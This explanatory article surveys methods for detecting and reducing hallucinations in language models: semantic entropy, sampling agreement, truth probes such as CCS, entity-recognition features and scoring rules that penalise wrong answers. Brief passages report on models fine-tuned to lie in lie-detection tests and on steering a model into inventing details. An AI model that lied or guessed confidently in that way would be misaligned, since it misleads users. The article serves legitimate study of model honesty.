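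Comparing answers word for word would count every change of wording as disagreement. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are therefore in the same group if the question was "What is the capital of France?"
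3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get the probability *p* of each meaning, scaled so that they total 1, and calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. A simpler version that ignores the token probabilities and uses the share of answers in each group as *p* worked about as well.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about the Moon's diameter. Six give the right figure (meaning A), three give the radius instead (B), and one swaps two digits (C).

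| Meaning | Number of answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,475 kilometers | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| B: 1,737 kilometers | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| C: 3,745 kilometers | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. A program that compared the answers character by character would find ten different answers, each with a share of 0.1, and an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. It would also get 2.30 nats if all ten answers gave the right diameter in different words, although the semantic entropy would then be zero.

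Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real Google searches and maths word problems. They used six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. P(True) scored 0.698, entropy without grouping by meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.687. An AUROC of 0.79 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, the method ranks the wrong one as more likely to be correct about a fifth of the time. The models are old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

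Some errors come from how answers are grouped by meaning. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the program counted them as two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without contradicting each other. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy of those answers predicted false claims better than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) had a slight advantage only after the researchers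 discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims.

An entropy of 0.90 nats can rank answers but isn't a probability, so it has no calibration error. The share of samples that agree with an answer can be used as a percentage instead. In the example, that share is 60% for the correct diameter.

### Long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues used this kind of agreement in the largest of the 2026 tests, which covered 685,000 responses to science and maths questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. A program could mark the answers because every question was multiple-choice or had a numerical answer.

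The test compared four methods on the same responses. Stated percentages clustered around a few high values and showed no relation to accuracy in the ordinary fine-tuned models. They were somewhat more useful in gpt-oss on the hardest questions. P(True) was close to 100% for many models, whether or not the answer was right. Claim-conditioned probability multiplies together a confidence value for each token, so it falls towards zero in any long answer. For example, a thousand tokens at 99% each give about 0.004%.

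Only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and measured how often the final answers matched, ignoring differences in reasoning. Their explanation, which they did not test, is that the other methods measure how certain a model appears along one line of reasoning, while agreement measures whether separate attempts reach the same conclusion.

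The results for stated percentages look worse than those of Michael and colleagues, who found a strong relation between confidence and accuracy. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a model's stated confidence may not reflect an error in a long calculation. Stated confidence may therefore be more useful for short factual answers than for long derivations, but neither study compared the two directly.

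Measuring agreement also takes more computation, about ten times as much for ten long responses as for one. Software must also be able to tell when two answers match, which is easy for a number or a letter but much harder for an essay. The test didn't include open-ended questions.

### Questions with several right answers

Disagreement among a model's repeated answers is a poor sign of error when a question has more than one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, use the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 sampled answers, six are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and two are wrong. 90% of the samples are right, but only 30% agree with the answer "acetaminophen".

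The MACE benchmark, built to study this problem, has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. A typical task is to name one person who won a certain award between two given years. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its confidence fell on every measure in the table. The last two columns show AUROC for questions with a single right answer and for an even mixture of all four kinds.

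| Measure | Confidence, one right answer | Confidence, six right answers | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 51.3% | 35.9% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities, averaged | 77.6% | 71.0% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Stated percentage | 94.8% | 92.3% | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Agreement among repeated answers was the best calibrated of these measures on questions with one right answer, but it underestimated accuracy by 26 points on questions with six. It still ranked answers better than P(True) or a stated percentage did. Stated percentages barely changed with the number of right answers, but they were above 90% on questions the model got wrong about half the time. Token probabilities ranked these short answers about as well as agreement did, so they can still be useful even though they failed on long scientific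 answers.

The problem was worse in the larger model. As the number of right answers to a question rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama but by only 5.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model knowing more of the right answers and alternating among them.

One proposed method adds up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of checking whether the answers agree. If a model has learned two right answers, it may give each a high probability, so the total is high even though the answers differ. If it hasn't learned an answer, each sampled answer has a low probability and the total stays low. This method raised the AUROC on the mixture modestly, from 0.75 to 0.77, but it can't be used with a chatbot whose token probabilities are unavailable. The questions in MACE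 also follow fixed templates, and most real questions don't come with a known number of right answers.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Suppose the misprinted diameter of 3,745 kilometers had spread through the training data. The model might then give that figure in all ten samples. Semantic entropy would be zero and agreement 100%, the same scores as if all ten answers were correct. Taking more samples would not reveal the error. Asking the model whether the figure is correct might not reveal it either, because the model's judgement was shaped by the same data.

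Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only for errors they call confabulations, in which a model's wrong answer depends on chance. For example, when they asked a model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. They exclude common misconceptions learned from training data, systematic errors of reasoning, and false statements that training has rewarded.

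How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors are consistent. The AUROC tests counted errors of every kind, and semantic entropy still did best, which suggests that many of the older models' mistakes were arbitrary. Müller and colleagues saw no sign that repeated errors were widespread in their test. But exam questions usually have well-documented answers, so models may repeat false beliefs more often on subjects where the training text itself is wrong. Newer models may also make fewer arbitrary mistakes, which would make consistent ones a larger share of the total. Catching consistent errors requires comparing the answer with evidence the model didn't produce, such as a reliable document.

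## Do a model's internal activations show whether its answer is true?

Asking a model the same question again won't reveal an error it makes every time, but its internal activations might, because they hold much more information than the answer does. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each token as it reads or writes. It computes them in layers, each working on the output of the one before, and a model with 7 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 activations per token in each layer. Researchers train classifiers called probes on these numbers to separate true statements from false ones. Probes do this well on simple statements, but they often seem to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether the model recognises the subject.

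A probe that appears to detect truth could be tracking whether the statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, or whether the model has stored any information about the subject. Four hypothetical answers about the Moon's diameter show how these differ.

| What the model learned and wrote | True? | Believed? | Stored knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned 3,475 kilometers and wrote it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
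| Learned the misprint, 3,745 kilometers, and wrote it | No | Yes | Yes, but wrong |
| Learned no figure and guessed 3,000 kilometers | No | No | No |
| Learned 3,475 kilometers but wrote 1,000 because a user asked for a lie | No | No | Yes |

A test that contains only answers like those in the first and third rows can't show which of the three a probe tracks.

### Training a probe on labelled statements

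A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(θ · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. To train the probe, researchers run the model over statements labelled true or false and record the activations for one token in one layer. They then adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probabilities fit the labels. They usually choose a token at the end of the statement, because a model that reads from left to right hasn't seen the whole statement before then. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if it separates true statements from false ones.

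Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a small neural network as the probe instead of a linear formula. They wrote 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly by filling a template from a table of facts. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and swapping in a number from another row makes it false. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject. In the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, against 50% for guessing. Asking OPT directly, with a few solved examples, did little better than guessing.

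The probe was also a better guide to truth than the probability of the sentence, which depends heavily on length and wording. OPT gave a very low probability to a sentence that called Kevin Durant a basketball player but misspelled his name, and the probe still marked it as true. The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, at 64% in the best layer. Adjusting the cutoff raised this to 71%. GPT-4, given only the text of those sentences, was right about 84% of them.

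### Statements that contain "not"

A new topic is a fairly easy test for a probe. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt these probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and added "not" to the test statements. Probes that had labelled 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly got only 37% to 41% right on the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. They had probably learned something like whether the words in a statement belong together, and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" contains the same familiar pairing as the true version. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

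Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with cleaner data and larger models. They used short, uncontroversial statements about where cities are, which of two numbers is larger and what Spanish words mean, and included negated versions of some. They read the activations of Llama 2 models at the full stop. Their preferred probe, called a mass-mean probe, needs no gradual fitting. Its direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

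θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, finds the boundary that best separates a model's activations on true statements from its activations on false ones. An unrelated feature may change the angle of that boundary, so the probe's direction may not be the one that represents truth.

In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translation statements as true or false. Training on statements together with their opposites helped, as expected if earlier probes had picked up features that reverse under negation. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such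 sentences, so the truth probes must have used other information.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation for the failures on negation. It reports two directions, one that separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", and another along which true and false statements switch sides when negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds that not every model has a consistent truth direction and that more capable models are more likely to have one. Better data and larger models therefore seem able to reduce the problem with negation.

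### Contrast-Consistent Search

These probes are trained on labeled statements, and people can label only statements whose truth they already know. This limits the probes on questions people can't answer, where they would be most useful. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It searches for a direction in the activations that is logically consistent, for example by giving a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

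The program first turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the model on both and records the activations. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so the program subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

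loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, it would allow a probe that always outputs 50%. The other term, the confidence loss, prevents this by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities unless it is close to zero.

| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
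|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so CCS splits answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labelling was more accurate, so it can't score below 50%. The confidence loss also pushes a probability of 0.6 towards 1 however unsure the model is, so the output isn't a calibrated confidence.

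CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed at about 83%. This suggests that the activations still contained the right answer when the model wrote a wrong one. Most of the other models were not misled, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

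### Banana, shed and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that many features other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss, contrary to what Burns and colleagues had argued. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, let *h* be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe that gives *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of exactly zero, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Yet these probabilities don't depend on which answer is correct. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and whether training finds one depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

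The researchers therefore added prominent features on purpose. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a set of movie reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones without the extra word, but adding it reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, and many of the probes instead identified the random word perfectly.

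In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another version, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and so always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for those texts, while two simpler unsupervised methods remained accurate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes that predicted Alice's opinion of the review may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

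Levinstein and Herrmann had already seen CCS fail without any planted distraction. On LLaMA 30B, with simple statements and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers they report, the probe had learned to recognise negation, which CCS was meant to prevent by subtracting the average activations of the positive and negated statements separately. In the last layer, the probe gave positive statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true.

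*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that CCS implicitly assumes knowledge will be the most prominent feature left once the program has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". The paper's method groups similar activations and normalises each group separately. This can remove a distraction like the random words, but it doesn't distinguish the model's own knowledge from Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues expect that problem to last, because a model trained on the internet benefits from representing what many different people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

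### Does a probe find the model's beliefs?

Labels don't solve this problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit the labels about as well as truth does, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Researchers can rule out some of these by choosing better statements, but they can't confidently label statements whose truth is disputed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from common belief. In the Moon example, a probe for common belief would classify a misprint as true if it had spread widely enough.

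A probe can also predict truth accurately without detecting the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't use them when he buys shares. By the same reasoning, a pattern of activations can count as a belief only if the model uses it.

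Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses the truth direction by changing its activations. They gave Llama 2 a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked false one, such as a wrong Spanish translation, and added the truth direction to the model's activations. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means the model's verdict didn't change and 1 means it called false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 with a mass-mean direction computed from statements about cities and their negations. It scored 0.95 in the reverse test, where they subtracted the direction from the activations for true statements.

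This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than accuracy alone. But a direction taken from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.68 on false statements, even though it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. High scores therefore don't establish that a direction represents only truth.

Probes also have to do better than asking the model, and this has become harder since 2023. In lie-detection tests reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, models that judged whether their own statements were truthful had an average AUROC of 0.82, even though some had been fine-tuned to lie. The best technique, which used a model fine-tuned for honesty as the judge, reached 0.88.

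### The tokens that state the answer

Most early probes read the last token of a response, which may come long after the answer itself. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes at different token positions. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", the exact answer is "Hartford", since changing it would change whether the response is correct. The researchers used a language model to find these exact answer tokens, then trained linear probes on the activations there.

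The table gives the AUROC for two of the models on trivia questions and maths problems.

| Method | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), the model's own verdict | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
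| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The signal is already fairly strong at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. At that point it presumably reflects whether the model can answer questions of that kind, since there is no answer yet to be true or false. The signal weakens as the model starts writing, then peaks at the exact answer.

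Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task often failed on another. It transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but on other tasks it did no better than token probabilities. They conclude that models represent several kinds of truth rather than one. This is compatible with the transfer from numbers to Spanish that Marks and Tegmark found, because Marks and Tegmark used only short statements that were easy for the model to judge. The ten datasets Orgad and colleagues used also included sentiment and pronoun resolution, where "correct" means something quite different. Developers should therefore test a probe on the task it will monitor.

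Orgad and colleagues also found that probes could sometimes identify the right answer from the activations when the model usually wrote a wrong one. A second set of probes predicted what kind of error a model was likely to make, including whether it would repeat one wrong answer or give many different ones. This could help catch the consistent errors that repeated sampling misses, if it worked on current models, but the study tested only four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

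### Knowledge recall

Several results suggest that probes mainly detect stored knowledge. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labelled a question "known" if all of a model's repeated answers were right and "unknown" if all were wrong. Linear probes trained explicitly to detect this knowledge, rather than truth, predicted the labels accurately from the middle layers onwards. The task was easier because the paper left out questions with mixed results.

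Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether probes can detect the difference. Their experiment separates two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston may answer that she was born in Portland. A model that answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago has learned a strong connection between Obama and Chicago but applied it to the wrong question.

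To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed by more than the average for correct answers, the error was an associated hallucination, like the one about Obama. Otherwise it was unassociated. Llama-3-8B answered 12,293 questions and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Existing detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. For associated errors, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69. The activations for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, as if the model had recalled a fact in the usual way. Some of this similarity is inevitable, because the sorting method classes errors as associated when they depend on the subject as much as correct answers do. But the researchers found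 the same similarity when they disrupted other parts of the model's computation.

Associated errors were also more common for famous subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. They made up about 1% of all errors for the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, but nearly 30% for the most-viewed. Fine-tuning the model to decline had the same weakness. The model learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

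A probe that can only output "true" or "false" may make this confusion worse, because it can't indicate when the model has no information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with a third category for statements that the model can't place as either.

### Invented names in long answers

A probe that detects missing knowledge can still be useful, because models often make up details when they don't know the real ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) built probes that check names, dates and citations as the model writes. To get training data, they had a language model with web search check the entities in long responses and label the tokens of any that were fabricated. The trained probes score every token, so software can highlight an invented court case as soon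 as it appears.

On long responses from Llama-3.3-70B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They also need much less computation because they reuse activations from the original answer, while semantic entropy requires generating more answers. The probes outperformed the other methods in all four model families tested. They could also detect wrong answers to maths problems, although their training labels covered only entities. Labels made for one model's responses also worked for training probes on other models, so the expensive process of checking every name against the web doesn't have to be repeated for each model.

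The transfer to maths is more encouraging than Orgad and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because the training data was more varied. But the labels still apply to names, dates and similar details, so a false claim without any of these may be missed.

### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Research on how models recognise names suggests a possible mechanism for these results. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found some features that were active for athletes, films and other subjects the model could recall facts about, and others that were active for subjects it could not.

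Strengthening the "unknown" features made the model refuse questions about subjects it knew, and strengthening the "known" features made it invent details about subjects it would otherwise have refused to discuss. The features came from the model before fine-tuning, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning seems to have reused an existing ability to recognise names.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it declines to answer. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model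 answered chess.

This account predicts errors when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the facts, because recognising the name is enough to suppress the refusal. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper by other people. The evidence covers a few names in a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and the researchers traced the circuit in a simplified copy of the model before testing it in the original. But the Karpathy error closely resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found hardest to detect. In both cases, the model has stored knowledge about the subject, so a probe that responds to this knowledge would give the wrong answer a high score.

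## Why do models guess, and can they be trained to hold back or state fair odds?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name can switch off the default refusal even when the model has no answer stored. Models guess in such cases partly because pretraining teaches them to write text that resembles their training data, including statements about facts they have barely seen, and because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". In several experiments, changing what developers reward made models decline to answer more often or state more accurate odds.

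### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a pretrained model can be expected to make some false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should give some probability to sentences like this, because people write them. But no rule determines who ate what, so almost any such sentence the model makes up will be false.

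How often this happens depends on how many facts the training data leaves out. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this from the share of training examples that give a fact found in no other example. Suppose ten sentences give birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of someone who appears only once. The share is two in ten, so about 20% of further birthday sentences should contain a birthday that isn't in the data. Ten sentences are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for millions.

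A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it hasn't seen. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right date, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. Calibration here means that, among the pieces of information the model generates with a given probability, the average frequency in real text equals that probability. It doesn't refer to the confidence the model states.

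For *n* training documents, the simplest form of the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

This is informative only if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. For birthdays, the term with the ratio of facts to falsehoods is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which leaves nothing of the 20%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version with much smaller corrections, which also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer. With *N* training examples and at least *m* wrong answers to each question, it gives

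error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. For 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates, the corrections other than δ total 2 points, so a calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

Both versions assume error-free training data and facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala also assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the world doesn't change, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true once the training data is known. The last condition fails if some people eat the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit and guess correctly. *Innovation* (2026) describes a weaker condition, in which an unseen statement may be more likely than average to be true, but only by up to a fixed factor. It also separates two conclusions: that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods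 whenever the unseen share exceeds the error term, and that the rate of falsehoods is then roughly equal to that share.

The argument doesn't apply to facts that appear several times, such as national capitals, which models rarely get wrong. It doesn't explain invented references either, because the title of a real paper usually appears on many pages, including publication indexes and its authors' CVs. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause of those errors. They also find no statistical reason for a model to get sums wrong, since it can learn the rules of arithmetic.

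The proof also doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can avoid it by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a database of answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it does poorly at modeling ordinary text, which is the goal of pretraining.

### From judging statements to writing them

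The 2025 paper derives its result from a more general one, which covers errors of any kind. It turns the language model into a judge of whether a statement is valid. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. Half of the test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half of false ones chosen at random. The paper proves that

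error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each false statement accounts for 1/(2|*E*|) of it, but the judge accepts one only if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is twice as much.

Here δ is the gap between the share of the model's own output that the judge accepts and the share of training text that it accepts. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down or up would lower the loss.

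Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. No information was missing, but the model reads the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted one. A better model can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a birthday that its training data doesn't contain.

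### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Fine-tuning could teach a pretrained model to decline to answer. But DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. They blame such guessing on the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions an honest refusal might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a false statement.

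They propose to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, and to print this rule in the question. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. The table shows expected scores at two confidence levels.

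| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score for answering at 60% confidence | Score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

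Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty and to build penalties into the main benchmarks instead of a separate hallucination test. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can do best under every possible penalty unless it is always right. Stating the penalty in the question lets one model guess freely in a quiz and hold back when the penalty for a mistake is high.

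Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring rule matters. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the preprint for general readers, compares the two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns show their scores with the penalties applied, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
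|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Both models might have answered differently if the questions had stated a penalty for errors.

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which all now have successors. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The program kept the first answer if they agreed and declined to answer if they didn't. This method reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. The paper reports that scoring with stated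 penalties for wrong answers gives developers a reason to adopt the method.

### Objections to the diagnosis

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can't teach it when to say it. On this view, a language model can't detect when it lacks a basis for an answer, so it learns refusal as another pattern of words, which it reproduces in contexts that resemble its training examples.

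This objection goes too far, because models do carry some information about what they know. A model's answers to a repeated question vary more when it is unsure, and the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect whether it declines. A learned pattern of declining is also enough if the model declines in the right places. But the objection is stronger for errors in which the model recalls the wrong fact about a familiar subject. In experiments by Cheang and colleagues, training a model to decline did not prevent most of these errors.

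Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that teaching models to decline only conceals the problem. They blame an imbalance in the training data. If a corpus states that Brand A's shoes are red 1,000 times more often than it states that Brand B's are blue, the model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" regardless of brand. The model then gives the fact about Brand B a low probability even though it was in the training data, which is a different failure from the fact being absent.

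The proposed remedy first uses a program to collect the false answers to which the model gives the highest probability. Further training then lowers the probability of those answers relative to the true one, alongside ordinary training on the true statement. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 16.3% to 48.6%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary continued training. The improved model still got more than half of the questions wrong, so it would need to decline often. The method also requires the right answers in advance.

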